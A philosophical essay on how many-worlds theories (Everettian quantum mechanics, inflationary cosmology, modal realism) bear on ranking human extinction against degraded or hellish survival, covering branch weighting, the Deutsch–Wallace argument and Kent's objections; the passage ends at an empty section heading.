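# Degraded survival or extinction: how the existence of many worlds changes the comparison

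## Extinction, degraded survival and the kinds of many worlds

Human extinction is the permanent end of humanity and its descendants. Philosophers who ask how bad it would be usually compare two futures of a single world, one with people and one without. But several theories in physics and philosophy imply that there are many worlds, and that humanity flourishes in some of them whatever happens in this one. If such a theory is true, philosophers may need to revise both this comparison and the one between extinction and a future in which humanity survives but fares badly.

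Suppose that a plague will either kill everyone or spare ten thousand people. The survivors will have descendants for a million years, but their society will never recover, and hunger and disease will fill most of their lives. A government can influence which outcome occurs. If there is only one world, the government's choice depends mainly on whether such lives are worth living. If there are many, humanity is flourishing elsewhere, so its end here may be a smaller loss. Choosing survival may also be harder to justify, since humanity will continue to exist without these survivors. Or perhaps the other worlds don't matter to the choice, because the survivors will be just as hungry whatever happens elsewhere.

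### Outcomes short of flourishing

Extinction here means that humanity ends in one world, and it implies nothing about the others. Degraded survival is a future in which humanity persists but permanently falls far short of what it could have been. The lives in it may be good, neutral or bad on balance. Hellish survival is the worst form of degraded survival, in which suffering outweighs everything good and the future has negative total value. The future of the plague's survivors may or may not be hellish.

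Much of the literature classes both extinction and degraded survival as existential risks. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard definition, an existential risk threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Bostrom lists four classes: extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (Anthis, 2022) points out that all four concern the loss of something good, so a dull future and a future of torture can fall into the same class. Anthis prefers to separate population risks, which threaten the number of individuals who will ever live, from quality risks, which threaten how good their lives will be. Extinction is the extreme population risk, while hellish survival is a quality risk.

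In the plague case, nearly everyone now alive dies either way, so the difference between the process of dying out and its result matters. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) distinguishes going extinct (the process) from being extinct (the state afterwards). On what Torres calls equivalence views, only the process is bad, and the deaths of the last ten thousand people are bad in the same way as any other ten thousand deaths. On further-loss views, the absence of later people, or of what they would have achieved, is also bad. Pro-extinctionists think being extinct would be better than continuing to exist, though most condemn any means of extinction that involves killing.

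Derek Parfit famously claimed that the difference between 99% of humanity dying and everyone dying is far greater than the difference between peace and 99% dying. This is a further-loss view, and it is persuasive because of what the remaining 1% might go on to achieve. Degraded survival removes most of that potential, so it is much less clear what the last 1% is worth if they are the plague's survivors.

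Ranking extinction against survival requires a zero point. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, describes the usual assumption that a life is worth living if its lifetime welfare is above a certain level and not worth living if it is below. On the additive view, which philosophers call the total view, the value of a future is the sum of the lifetime welfare of everyone in it. An empty future has a value of zero, and a future with N people whose average welfare is w has a value of N × w. Survival is therefore better than extinction if w is positive and worse if w is negative.

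With ten thousand people per generation and a new generation every 25 years, the remnant would include 400 million lives over its million years. Survival is better than extinction by 400 million units if each life is worth +1, and worse by the same amount if each is worth −1. A small mistake about how bad hunger is can therefore reverse the ranking while leaving the difference in value just as large.

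People disagree about where zero lies. Anthis imagines a universe full of minds that feel very limited amounts of pleasure and boredom, which could be slightly good or slightly bad overall. Many people in dire conditions say they would rather live than die. This may be evidence of value that outsiders overlook, or it may be a bias.

Critical-level views deliberately raise the threshold. Their defenders subtract a fixed amount c from each person's welfare before adding, so a new life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds c. If c is 2, the 400 million lives at +1 contribute −400 million, even though each is worth living for the person who has it. One motive is to avoid the "repugnant conclusion", that enough lives barely worth living are better than any given population of excellent ones. But it also means that degraded survival can be worse than extinction even if no one has reason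 to regret their life.

Giving extinction the value zero is also a simplification. Most catastrophes that could kill all humans would leave many animals alive, and Mogensen notes that an engineered pandemic is unlikely to threaten distantly related species. Zero therefore represents only the absence of human lives, and other things of value or disvalue may remain.

### Whether survival is good on balance

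Mogensen calls survival "a kind of gamble", and philosophers disagree about the odds. Parfit leaned towards thinking that the future would be worth it, but he wrote only that our descendants might make it very good, which Mogensen remarks is much weaker than saying that they will.

Some of the disagreement is about values. Many people find it plausible that adding a miserable life makes the world worse while adding a happy life leaves it no better, a view called the procreation asymmetry. This seems to favour extinction, since any long future will contain some miserable people and the happy ones will not count in its favour. Mogensen thinks the inference fails because it assumes that a change for the worse, combined with a neutral change, always leaves the world worse overall. Suppose that Afryea exists alone with welfare 5. Adding Beom-seok at welfare 1 is neutral, so the pair (5, 1) is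 not worse than Afryea alone. The pair (4, 4) is better than (5, 1) because it is equal and has a higher total. So (4, 4) is not worse than Afryea alone either, although Afryea has lost a unit of welfare and the only other change was neutral. Neutral additions can therefore offset losses, but they can offset gains in the same way, so the asymmetry gives no clear support to either extinction or survival.

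Other disagreements are about what will happen. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz adopt the total view and assume that nearly all the value or disvalue at stake lies in futures where humanity's descendants settle space. Projecting today's world outwards does not settle whether the overall value is positive or negative. In their model, it is positive if they weight each creature by its number of neurons, but negative if they weight by the square root of that number, which gives small wild animals more importance.

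Brauner and Grosse-Holz mainly argue that future people, with better tools and more time to think, will probably value either what we would value on reflection or things to which we are indifferent. Very few possible preferences are precisely the opposite of ours, so deliberate effort should produce more good than bad. The argument's weak point, which they acknowledge, is side effects. People built factory farming to get meat, but it does enormous harm to animals. Through indifference, a more powerful civilisation could harm powerless beings, perhaps including digital minds, on a far greater scale.

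They also don't find much reassurance in leaving the decision about expansion to later generations, since a civilisation with bad values is the least likely to stop expanding. They modelled this "option value" using a 90% interval of −0.9 to 0.9 for the value of the future, and it came to 0.07. A stronger consideration for pessimists may be that, after extinction, some other civilisation could settle the same space, with values further from ours.

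Anthis considers these arguments alongside a longer list, including the use of suffering as a threat, humanity's record of harming other humans and animals, and the possibility that suffering is easier to produce than anything valuable. Anthis scored each argument and tried several ways of adding up the scores. About 30% of the totals were strongly negative, 40% slightly negative and 30% slightly positive, with hardly any strongly positive. Anthis stresses that these are one person's guesses, and the percentages describe only their spread, but they still make it hard to assume by default that the future will be very good.

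All this tells us less about the plague's survivors than one might expect. Mogensen proposes that, to judge how bad an extinction would be, we should imagine its cause away as completely as possible. We judge the death of a pedestrian hit by a bus in the same way, by the life she would have had without the accident and not by a few weeks of life with fatal injuries. That seems right for extinction, but it leaves out the futures in which the disaster strikes and people live through it. The survivors would lack the tools and coordination on which Brauner and Grosse-Holz base their optimism. They would also lack the power to fill galaxies with suffering. The worst futures probably require a technically very capable civilisation, so poverty and hellish survival on a large scale are different dangers.

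### Three theories of many worlds

In 1957 the physicist Hugh Everett proposed a version of quantum theory in which every outcome of a measurement occurs in its own world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002, last revised June 2026) defines a world as the totality of macroscopic objects, such as stars, cities and people, in a definite state. Worlds split everywhere, not only in laboratories, and all of them are branches of a single universe.

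A world at any given moment has one past and many futures. The branches in which the plague kills everyone and those in which ten thousand people survive therefore share the same ancient Rome and the same living people until they split. Some philosophers say instead that the worlds were always separate but exactly alike until then, though according to the entry, nothing in the standard mathematics corresponds to such worlds. Our choices affect future branches because they change the state from which those branches grow. Branches that have already separated from ours are, for practical purposes, out of reach, because making them interfere with ours would require reversing large-scale events with a precision far beyond any foreseeable technology.

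Everett's theory has a natural way to weight branches: each branch's weight is the squared size of its amplitude, a number given by quantum theory. The weights of all branches add up to 1. If an experiment has an ordinary probability of 1/3 for some result, the branches with that result carry 1/3 of the weight of the world that split. People in a branch of tiny weight feel nothing unusual. Whether branch weight also measures how much we should care about a branch is a further question.

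A different kind of many worlds comes from cosmology. According to the theory of inflation, extremely fast expansion preceded what we call the big bang, and in practically all models it never stops everywhere. It ends in some places, leaving "island universes" like ours, and continues between them. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin, in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, argue from this to the conclusion that everything physically possible happens somewhere:

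1. An island universe is infinite from the inside, so it contains infinitely many regions of any given size.
2. Only finitely many distinct histories can unfold in a finite region over a finite time. Histories that are too similar interfere with one another, and quantum theory does not treat them as alternatives.
3. The regions develop independently, and each possible history has some chance of occurring in each of them. With probability 1, every possible history then occurs in infinitely many regions.

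If they are right, infinitely many planets exactly like ours lose everyone to the plague and infinitely many escape it. These planets lie in our own space and time, but normally much too far away for us to affect. But Knobe and colleagues point out that if the dark energy driving the universe's accelerating expansion fades over time, there is no limit on how far we could travel. Even then, travellers would have visited only finitely many of these planets by any given date.

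Knobe and colleagues call the other regions "unquestionably real", which is too strong. *Gambling on the existence of other universes* (2016) contains an objection to a similar argument by the physicist Max Tegmark. A theorem by Émile Borel guarantees infinitely many successes in an endless run of independent trials if the chances of success add up to infinity. But the theorem concerns an idealised kind of randomness. Measurements of the early universe's fluctuations agree with a standard random pattern, which is far from showing that the fluctuations would produce every possible arrangement of matter somewhere.

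Regions can also be weighted, though the weighting is more contestable. Infinitely many civilisations survive and infinitely many do not, so the ratio of the two totals is undefined. Knobe and colleagues instead count within a sphere and let the sphere grow. The ratio approaches a limit, which they call the frequency, and the frequency of a history equals its quantum probability. This works within one island universe. Comparing regions across the whole inflating spacetime is harder, because the answer can depend on the method used to get a finite ratio from infinite totals. Alan Guth, who proposed inflation in 1981, considered one such method in *Inflationary Models and Connections to Particle Physics*. He found its results reasonable but could not say which principle of physics or probability made it correct. Albrecht and Phillips (2012) raise a related difficulty in *Origin of probabilities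 and their application to the multiverse*. When a theory contains many copies of an observer, its quantum state gives no probability that the observer is one copy rather than another. They would rather call the question unanswerable within the theory than assume a probability.

The philosopher David Lewis's modal realism is the most extravagant of the three theories. According to Lewis, every way that a world could be is the way that some world is. That includes worlds with different laws of physics, and all of them are as real as ours. They have no spatial, temporal or causal connection to our world. Knobe and colleagues stress that inflation, by contrast, is a theory about the actual universe that observations can support or undermine. Lewis's worlds also have no natural weighting, because they have no amplitudes and share no common space in which to draw a growing sphere.

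The three theories differ on what a government facing the plague can change. In Everett's universe, a policy that makes survival more likely increases the weight of the later branches in which people survive. In an infinite universe, the same policy changes the history of one region but not the frequency of survival across all regions. (Knobe and colleagues set aside the idea that our choice is evidence about what our exact copies choose, since we do not cause their choices.) In Lewis's theory, the collection of all worlds is the same whatever anyone does, which led Lewis to rethink what ethics should be about. More than one of these theories can be true. If Everett and the cosmologists are both right, each branch contains its own infinite universe.

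### Uncertainty about branches and uncertainty about facts

Suppose the government's advisers put the chance of extinction at 60%. On Everett's theory, this could describe two very different situations. It may be that 60% of our future branches, by weight, end in extinction and 40% do not. Or the advisers may be uncertain about a fixed fact, such as whether an existing virus can spread in cold air. In that case, the virus can spread this way in all of our future branches or in none of them, and the 60% measures the advisers' ignorance.

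Everyday chance is plausibly of the branching kind. Albrecht and Phillips argue that the probabilities we use successfully all originate in quantum fluctuations that ordinary processes amplify. They estimate that quantum uncertainty dominates the motion of air and water molecules within about one collision, and the motion of billiard balls after about eight. In their account of a coin toss, the random motion of molecules in the nervous system makes the timing of a signal uncertain by about a thousandth of a second. If a small coin is tossed at 5 metres per second, its rotation is then uncertain by roughly half a turn when the hand catches it, which is enough to decide between heads and tails. They present this as a plausibility argument that leaves out many complications. If it is correct, then on Everett's theory an ordinary coin toss produces branches with heads and branches with tails.

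The millionth digit of π, by contrast, is the same in every branch, even though a person who has never looked it up may reasonably give each digit a probability of 1/10. Albrecht and Phillips observe that chance can still enter a bet on π through the choice of which position to bet on. If dice select it, the position and hence the winner will differ between branches, but if everyone has already agreed on the millionth digit, the result will be the same in all of them. Albrecht and Phillips also distinguish a scientist's confidence in a theory from the randomness the theory describes. Confidence in Everett's theory is an example, because branching cannot make the theory true in some places and false in others.

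Real dangers often combine the two kinds of risk. An asteroid already heading for Earth may have missed it in branches that separated from ours long ago, because small disturbances grew over millions of years. All the branches that split off from today onward contain the same asteroid, though what people do about it may vary between them. The distinction matters because only branching guarantees survivors. With a 60% risk of the branching kind, humanity survives in branches with 40% of the weight, whereas a 60% risk that depends on a fixed fact may leave no survivors in any later branch.

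### Three policies

A stylised choice makes it possible to compare ways of valuing these outcomes. Let a flourishing branch have the value 100, a branch with degraded survival 5, one with extinction 0 and one with hellish survival −50. Degraded survival here is of the mildly good kind, with lives that are few and poor but worth living. A government can adopt one of three policies:

| Policy | Flourishing (100) | Degraded survival (5) | Extinction (0) | Hellish survival (−50) |
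|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 40% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| B | 38% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 45% | 0% | 45% | 10% |

If there is only one world, the percentages are probabilities, and the outcome in only one column happens. On Everett's theory, if the outcome depends on branching, the percentages are shares of branch weight, and every outcome with a positive percentage happens in some branch. If the outcome instead depends on an unknown but fixed fact, policy A gives a 40% chance that all later branches flourish and a 60% chance that all of them end in extinction.

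Policy B prevents extinction altogether, but it leads to poor survival instead and reduces flourishing by two percentage points. Policy C has five points more flourishing and fifteen points less extinction than Policy A, but a tenth of its outcomes are hellish.

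## How much each branch counts

On Everett's theory, each policy brings about every outcome it gives any weight. A government comparing policies therefore has to decide how much an outcome counts when it occurs in only some branches. The simplest proposal is to multiply the value of each branch by its weight and add the results.

### The weighted sum

For the three policies, the sums are:

- A: 0.40 × 100 + 0.60 × 0 = 40
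- B: 0.38 × 100 + 0.62 × 5 = 38 + 3.1 = 41.1
- C: 0.45 × 100 + 0.45 × 0 + 0.10 × (−50) = 45 − 5 = 40

B comes out slightly ahead, and A and C tie. Someone who believed in only one world would calculate the same totals by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results to get an expected value. The totals are the same because a branch's weight equals the ordinary probability of its outcome.

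Suppose a policy moves a share x of the weight from extinction to a degraded survival worth d. The total changes by x × d, which is a gain if d is positive and a loss if d is negative. Policy B also gives up two points of flourishing, so it beats A only if degraded survival is worth more than about 3.2. Neither result depends on the number of worlds, so on an additive, weighted view, branching alone does not change how extinction and degraded survival rank.

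After countless earlier splits, our branch has only a tiny share of the original weight. This does not change how the three policies rank, because it scales down all their totals by the same factor. The branches that have already separated from ours add the same amount to each total, because nothing we do affects them.

The expected total is also unchanged when we are uncertain about a fact that is the same in every branch. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the virus can spread in cold air. If it can, policy A leads to extinction in every branch. If it can't, policy A leads to flourishing in branches with 80% of the total weight. The expected total is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 80 = 40, as before.

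All of this assumes that what happens in one branch does not change the value of another, and that each branch's value should be multiplied by its weight. Philosophers of physics have debated the second assumption at length.

### Counting branches equally

The obvious alternative to weighting branches is to count them all equally. Hunger feels the same to people in a branch of tiny weight as it does to anyone else. *Ethics in Many Worlds* takes this idea seriously, and a comment beneath the essay quotes the physicist Lev Vaidman's remark that he would "see the same brightness" however small the measure of his existence. If an experience matters because of what it is like, it is hard to see why a branch's low weight should make it matter less.

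Suppose for simplicity that each outcome with any weight occurs in exactly one branch. The totals are then 100 for policy A, 105 for B and 50 for C. Policy C does badly because its hellish branch, with only 10% of the weight, now counts as much as its flourishing one. But if a physicist in C's flourishing branch measures whether an electron's spin is up or down, that branch becomes two. Policy C's total then rises to 150, the highest of the three, even though the measurement changed nobody's life.

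In Literary Hub's *If You Existed in Multiple Universes*, an extract from one of his books, the physicist Sean Carroll imagines a device that repeatedly measures the spin of electrons, doubling the number of branches each time. If every branch counts fully and the world is good on balance, anyone who ran the device would be the most moral person who ever lived. At one measurement per second, they would multiply the value of everything by about a billion billion in the first minute. If the world were bad on balance, running it would be the worst crime in history.

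Counting branches also makes later times outweigh earlier ones. *Ethics in Many Worlds* gives a toy model in which every world becomes ten worlds each day. Suppose you can book someone a five-hour spa treatment today or a two-hour treatment in ten days. By then there will be ten billion copies of the person, who will enjoy twenty billion hours in total, so the shorter treatment is far better. The same reasoning would make a civilisation's last day more important than everything before it. If the plague's survivors suffered for a million years and then had one pleasant day, their history would count as good overall. The essay adds that even a slight belief in Everett's theory would be enough for such conclusions to dominate, because so much more would be at stake if it were true.

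Carroll thinks one could avoid these results by giving up simple utilitarianism, which has other strange consequences anyway, but he prefers to multiply each branch's utility by its weight. Physicists already treat energy this way, because they find it is conserved across branches only if they multiply each branch's energy by its weight. In Carroll's picture, a measurement cuts the universe into thinner slices rather than creating a second full-size one. An idle measurement then leaves total utility unchanged, because the two new branches together have the weight of the old one. He allows an exception for people who care about how equally outcomes are spread across branches.

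The analogy with energy is suggestive, but it doesn't answer Vaidman's point. Conservation of energy does not imply conservation of value, and *Ethics in Many Worlds* objects that a mind does not matter more for being made of heavier parts. Another comment beneath the essay gives a better answer by treating weight as a generalised way of counting experiences, not as a property of them. A thousand toothaches are worse than one, even though no sufferer feels a thousand times the pain. Similarly, a low-weight branch could contain less suffering even if each person in it suffers just as intensely.

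In *Why the Many-Worlds Interpretation May Not Have Significant Ethical Implications*, Vinding gives another reason to deny that value grows over time. He thinks branching adds no new worlds, because the other worlds always existed and merely diverge from ours, like the strands of a fraying rope. Some physicists defend this picture by identifying Everett's branches with the distant regions of an inflating universe. Vinding's argument depends on this picture, which has no basis in the theory's standard mathematics. He also admits that his conclusion may be biased, since his brain "very much wants to preserve common sense".

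### Why nobody can count the branches

The philosopher David Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, makes a more basic objection to counting branches, which is that they have no definite number. Branches arise through decoherence, in which contact with the surroundings stops large-scale alternatives from interfering with one another. Decoherence does not fix how finely to divide these alternatives. A physicist could treat two slightly different arrangements of air molecules as one branch or as two, and nothing in the theory makes either choice correct. Branching also happens continuously, mostly because chaotic processes magnify tiny differences. The totals of 100, 105 and 50 for the three policies were therefore stipulated, and no fact could support them. The combined weight of the branches in which people survive, however, hardly depends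 on how finely one divides them.

The physicist Adrian Kent, in *One world versus many* (2013), replies that one could count people instead. If an experiment has three possible results, the observer could end up in any of three states of mind, each remembering a different result. She can reasonably say that she will have three successors, however many branches there are. If the successor who sees the first result then does another experiment with two possible results, there will be four successors. Kent suggests that the two who remember both experiments could each receive a caring weight of 1/6, and the other two 1/3 each. This rule is consistent and ignores quantum weights. But Kent concedes that stray cosmic rays and other disturbances would also produce slightly different minds, and that counting them all may be impossible in practice. He blames this on the vagueness of our theory of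 mind, and argues that an aim isn't irrational just because nobody can carry it out precisely.

Equal counting is also a poor guide to what we should expect to see. Suppose physicists repeat an experiment with two possible results a hundred times, and one result has 90% of the weight each time. If every sequence of results counts equally, nearly all the observers see each result about half the time. Real physicists would see a split of roughly 90 to 10, in line with the Born rule, the standard rule that a result's probability equals its weight. *The measure problem in no-collapse (many worlds) quantum mechanics* (2015) uses a similar argument to show how much depends on the choice of measure. It does not recommend equal counting, but it also denies that many-worlds theory gives the quantum weights any privileged status, so defenders of the weights need to explain why anyone should use them.

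### The Deutsch–Wallace argument

According to *Quantum fractionalism* (2019), the physicist David Deutsch at first postulated a continuum of universes, with each branch a set of identical universes and its weight the size of that set. Multiplying value by weight would then be much like counting people. But as *Everett's Multiverse and the World as Wavefunction* (2019) recounts, critics could object that he had chosen the measure just to get the right probabilities. In 1999 Deutsch argued instead that a rational person who believed Everett's theory would have to make decisions as if weights were probabilities, whether or not they were.

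Wallace turned this into a formal proof. He imagines an agent who knows that Everett's theory is true, knows the relevant weights, and chooses between acts that lead to different rewards in different branches. A reward is whatever the agent cares about, so it could be the survival of humanity. The agent can deliver any reward in all branches, split a branch into parts of any chosen weights, and erase the record of how a reward came about. Slight variations on any available act are also available. Wallace's requirements of rationality are, in plain words:

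1. The agent can rank any two acts or is indifferent between them, and the rankings fit together. If she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she prefers X to Z.
2. Her preferences are consistent over time. If her later selves in every branch would prefer one continuation to another, she prefers it now.
3. She does not care about microscopic details that make no difference on the scale of everyday life.
4. She does not care about branching as such. If a measurement changes nobody's reward, she does not mind whether it takes place.
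5. She cares about the physical state that an act produces, however she describes the act.
6. A sufficiently small change to two acts does not reverse her preference between them.

The proof begins with equal weights. Suppose an experiment has two results, each with half the weight. One act delivers a vaccine to a city if the result is "up", and another delivers it if the result is "down". In either case, the agent's later selves can erase the record of the result, and they don't mind doing so. After the erasure, both acts lead to exactly the same physical state, in which the city has the vaccine in branches with half the total weight and lacks it in the rest. The agent must therefore be indifferent between the two acts.

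Suppose the weights are unequal, and the city receives the vaccine in 2/3 of the weight. The agent can split that part into two branches of 1/3 each, and nobody minds the split. She must then treat the situation like an experiment with three equally weighted results, two of which bring the vaccine. Wallace extends this reasoning to show that the agent must be indifferent between any two acts that assign the same weight to each reward, however many branches they involve.

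The last step introduces degrees of value. On a scale where extinction is 0 and flourishing is 100, a value of 5 for degraded survival means that the agent would be equally content with degraded survival everywhere or with flourishing in 5% of the weight and extinction in the rest. Policy B leads to degraded survival in 62% of the weight, which she can replace with flourishing in 3.1% and extinction in 58.9%. Policy B is therefore as good as 41.1% flourishing and 58.9% extinction, which is better than A's 40% and 60%. The requirements thus imply that she should compare policies by the weighted sum.

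Wallace argues from the same requirements that branch counting would fail even if branches could be counted. Suppose an agent faces two branches, one of which brings a reward worth r, so the average value per branch is r/2. If her later self in the rewarded branch makes another measurement with two results, two of the three branches have the reward and the average rises to 2r/3. That later self doesn't care whether the measurement is made, but an agent who counts branches would want her to make it, which puts the agent in conflict with her future self. Wallace thinks a few such conflicts are tolerable in ordinary life, but they would make planning impossible in Everett's universe because branching never stops.

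He also directs the usual complaint at single-world theories. Philosophers generally assume without proof that people in a single world governed by chance should match their degrees of belief to the known chances. If his argument works, believers in Everett's theory can prove the corresponding principle.

*Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015) reorganised the derivation, found some problems and suggested corrections. The more serious dispute is about whether Wallace's premises are requirements of rationality.

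### Weight as a degree of care

Decision theory usually deals with choice under uncertainty, but an observer who knows that she is about to split seems to have nothing to be uncertain about. Some defenders of Everett's theory say that she should still wonder which of her successors she will become. In *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, Hilary Greaves (2003) thinks that this is a mistake, because an observer who knows that one successor will see "up" and another will see "down" knows everything there is to know about what will happen to her.

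Greaves argues that decision theory can do without the uncertainty. In a single world, Alice weighs the interests of several possible future selves because she doesn't know which will be real, but in Everett's universe they are all real, and she has reason to care about each. The numbers in the theory then measure how much she cares about each branch. Greaves calls this a caring measure and holds that it should equal branch weight.

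Her view suits the ethical question well, because a government can give 62% of its concern to the branches with degraded survival without pretending to be unsure whether they will exist. Caring about one's own successors still differs from caring about future generations, though the difference may be small. If people should use weights when planning for themselves, it would be odd to use different ones when planning for strangers.

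Greaves is less confident than Deutsch or Wallace that the measure can be proved. Earlier versions of the argument assumed that a rational agent does not care how someone carries out a measurement, as long as the quantity, the initial state and the rewards are the same. She thinks this is plausible for an agent who is uncertain about the result but hard to justify for one who knows that all the results will occur. She concludes that believers in Everett's theory should accept the caring measure as something close to a basic principle. On this view, the proof shows that the principle is coherent but would not persuade someone who rejected it.

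### Kent's objections

Kent doubts that agents in Everett's universe could have the complete preferences that the proof requires. Wallace himself says that branches have no exact boundaries. If so, the total weight of the branches with a given outcome is also inexact, if only slightly. Policies A and C tie at 40 only if the hellish branches of policy C have exactly 10% of the weight. If they could equally well have a billionth more or less, depending on how one defines a branch, there is no fact about which policy is better. The agent can't just declare them equal. Kent describes a long series of acts in which no neighbouring pair differs clearly but the first is definitely better than the last. If the agent were indifferent between every pair of neighbours, consistency would require her to be indifferent between the first and the last.

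Wallace can reply that his model is deliberately more precise than the world and that perfect rationality is always an idealisation. Kent thinks an approximate version of the proof would need a definition of approximate preference, and he does not see an obvious one. Kent is probably right that this weakens the claim that anyone is rationally required to use the weights. This problem matters much less to a government choosing between A and B, because nobody expects the blurring to be large enough to cancel a lead of 1.1.

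The argument may also be circular. Physicists identify branches by showing that certain alternatives stop interfering to a very good approximation, but that approximation relies on neglecting parts of the quantum state with very low weight. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics II* (2018) raises this problem among others, and concludes that Wallace's result does not show that it would be rational to decide by the Born rule. Greaves had already acknowledged that defenders of Everett's theory may need something like probability to justify neglecting low-weight branches.

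Kent's most original objections use imaginary universes simulated by technologically advanced beings. In each universe, the inhabitants have a machine with a red button. Whenever someone presses it, the beings delete that universe and start successors that are identical except for a new number, 0 or 1, on the machine's tape.

In the simplest case, the beings also write a number in the sky of each successor, and the two numbers in each pair add up to 1. These numbers follow the rules for weights, but they give nobody a reason to care more about one successor than another. Kent argues that a theory can contain weights that have no bearing on what anyone should do.

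In the *replicating multiverse*, the beings start three identical simulations with a 0 and one with a 1. This is an obvious reason to give outcome 0 three times the weight of outcome 1, at least if duplicate lives add value. After many presses, the tapes in most simulations are about three quarters zeros, so most inhabitants who infer the weights from their tapes get them right.

In the *qualia-enhancing multiverse*, there is only one simulation of each kind, but the inhabitants of the 0 simulation feel everything three times as intensely. They don't notice the change, because their memories become more intense too. Again it makes sense to care three times as much about what happens after a 0. But most tapes now contain about as many zeros as ones, so an inhabitant who uses the frequencies on her tape to work out how much each outcome matters will probably get the wrong answer.

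A caring measure can therefore differ from a measure of where observers are likely to find themselves. We need only a caring measure to calculate the weighted sum for policies A, B and C. We need the second kind of measure to treat our experiments as evidence for Everett's theory, because the theory has to explain why we see the frequencies that quantum theory predicts. If Wallace has established only how much we should care about each branch, he has not shown that our experiments support the theory that the branches exist.

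Greaves argued that how much someone cares about a branch determines the odds at which she should bet on its outcome, and that these odds should then guide how she revises her beliefs after an experiment. She called this connection a conjecture. Kent's qualia-enhancing multiverse is a direct challenge to it, because the appropriate odds there are three to one while nearly everyone sees roughly equal frequencies.

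Another reply treats the weights as real quantities of universes, as in the replicating multiverse. Kent thinks this is the most sympathetic way to read his opponents, but that they would have to add it to the theory. *Quantum fractionalism* revives the idea in a form that is meant to avoid this addition. It associates each quantum state with a continuum of identical universes and takes their measure from the geometry of the theory's own space of states. If this is legitimate, 62% of the weight is literally 62% of what exists after the split, and the caring measure and the measure of observers have the same source. The geometry certainly supplies a natural number for each branch, but it is much less clear that it also supplies a population of universes for that number to measure.

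Carroll offers a more modest defence. He derives the weights by considering an observer who has already split but has not yet looked at the result. She knows the whole quantum state but not which branch she is in, and he argues that her confidence in each possibility should match its weight. He then proposes, without proving it, that the same weights apply to utility. This is enough for someone who wants a reasonable way to compare policies and doesn't need to show that every alternative is irrational. Kent agrees that the weighted sum, where it is well defined, is a defensible strategy, but denies that it is the only rational one. He lists several others that respond to how good and bad outcomes are distributed.

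### Very rare hellish branches

Multiplying by weight makes most rare branches negligible, but not if their value is extreme. Kent considers a branch with a weight of 10⁻²⁵ and a utility of −10³⁰. Its contribution to the total is

10⁻²⁵ × (−10³⁰) = −10⁵ = −100,000.

If policy B created such a branch and policy A did not, B's total would fall from 41.1 to about −99,959. Everything else in the comparison would be irrelevant, including whether humanity flourishes or dies out in the other branches.

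Kent points out that the Deutsch–Wallace argument places no limit on how large utilities can be, so the weighted utilities may have no finite total. For example, if ever rarer branches have weights of 1/2ⁿ and utilities of −3ⁿ, each contributes −(3/2)ⁿ. The contributions grow in size as the branches become rarer, so their sum diverges. In practice, he thinks, people would have to ignore branches below some weight and average the rest, with no assurance that the result is close to the true average.

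The choice between extinction and degraded survival depends mainly on whether a policy changes the weight of the rare hellish branches. If A and B both lead to the same ones, each loses 100,000 and B stays ahead by 1.1. But preventing extinction keeps people alive in branches that would otherwise be empty, and some of those branches could become hellish. If a hellish branch can be as bad as −10³⁰, an extra weight of just over 10⁻³⁰ is enough to cancel B's lead. Rare branches with enormous positive value would have the opposite effect, and nobody can estimate weights this small for either kind.

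Some people may feel that no amount of flourishing could compensate for a hellish branch, however small its weight. Wallace observes that this violates his requirement that small changes should not reverse preferences, though one could drop the requirement and allow infinitely bad outcomes. Reducing the weight of hellish branches would then take priority over everything else, so a reduction of 10⁻²⁵ would justify extinction in all the other branches.

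All of these difficulties also arise in a single world. There, a 10⁻²⁵ probability of an outcome worth −10³⁰ still contributes −100,000 to the expected value, and an infinite series of ever less likely disasters can leave the expected value undefined. Someone who thinks we may ignore sufficiently small probabilities in a single world can say the same about sufficiently small branch weights. A limit on how bad an outcome can be would help equally in both cases.

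Neglecting a terrible outcome can still seem worse if it certainly happens in a few branches than if it almost certainly never happens. The philosopher David Pearce concludes from Everett's theory that we should be extremely cautious, for instance when driving, to minimise the number of branches in which we injure anyone. Vinding disagrees, because extreme caution can also prevent people from reducing suffering elsewhere, and in some branches it will. He thinks that we should reduce expected suffering as much as we can, and that a small chance of a terrible outcome gives us just as much reason to act whether there is one world or many.

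## Does survival elsewhere make extinction here less bad?

The weighted sum gives each branch a value that does not depend on what happens in the others. Extinction is the most natural place to doubt this. If a species of bird dies out on one island but thrives on another, conservationists usually mind less than if it had died out everywhere. One might think about humanity in the same way:

1. Humanity survives elsewhere, whatever we do.
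2. What makes extinction especially bad, apart from the deaths it involves, is that humanity would be gone.
3. So extinction here is not especially bad.

The argument applies only to the loss that many people see in there being no one left, beyond the harm of the process of dying out. It does not make that process less bad, since a plague victim gains nothing from healthy people in another branch. It therefore makes no difference on equivalence views, which hold that only the process is bad.

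### Which humanity survives

Whether humanity survives elsewhere depends partly on what "humanity" means. In their account of the infinite universe, Knobe and colleagues claim only that everything that could happen to you will happen to some exact duplicate of you, not that it will happen to you. Philosophers call this the difference between a token and a type. Two copies of a novel are two tokens of one type, and burning one destroys that token but leaves the type in existence.

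The people exactly like us in distant regions descend from other ancestors on other planets. If the cosmologists are right, humanity as a type will survive whatever we do, but the token that evolved on this planet may not. The argument therefore succeeds only if the type is what we would mind losing. Someone who minds losing the token can accept everything the cosmologists say and still think extinction here is especially bad. They can also accept Lewis's modal realism, because Lewis holds that nobody exists in more than one world and that the people in other worlds who most resemble us are our "counterparts" rather than us.

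In Everett's theory, by contrast, the branches that split off after today contain the later lives of people alive now, followed by their descendants. Survivors in those branches have as good a claim to be this humanity as the survivors of any ordinary disaster. But there may be no such survivors, because a danger that depends on an already fixed fact may kill everyone in all the later branches. The only survivors would then be in branches that separated from ours earlier, and they would share our history only up to that point.

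### Four kinds of concern

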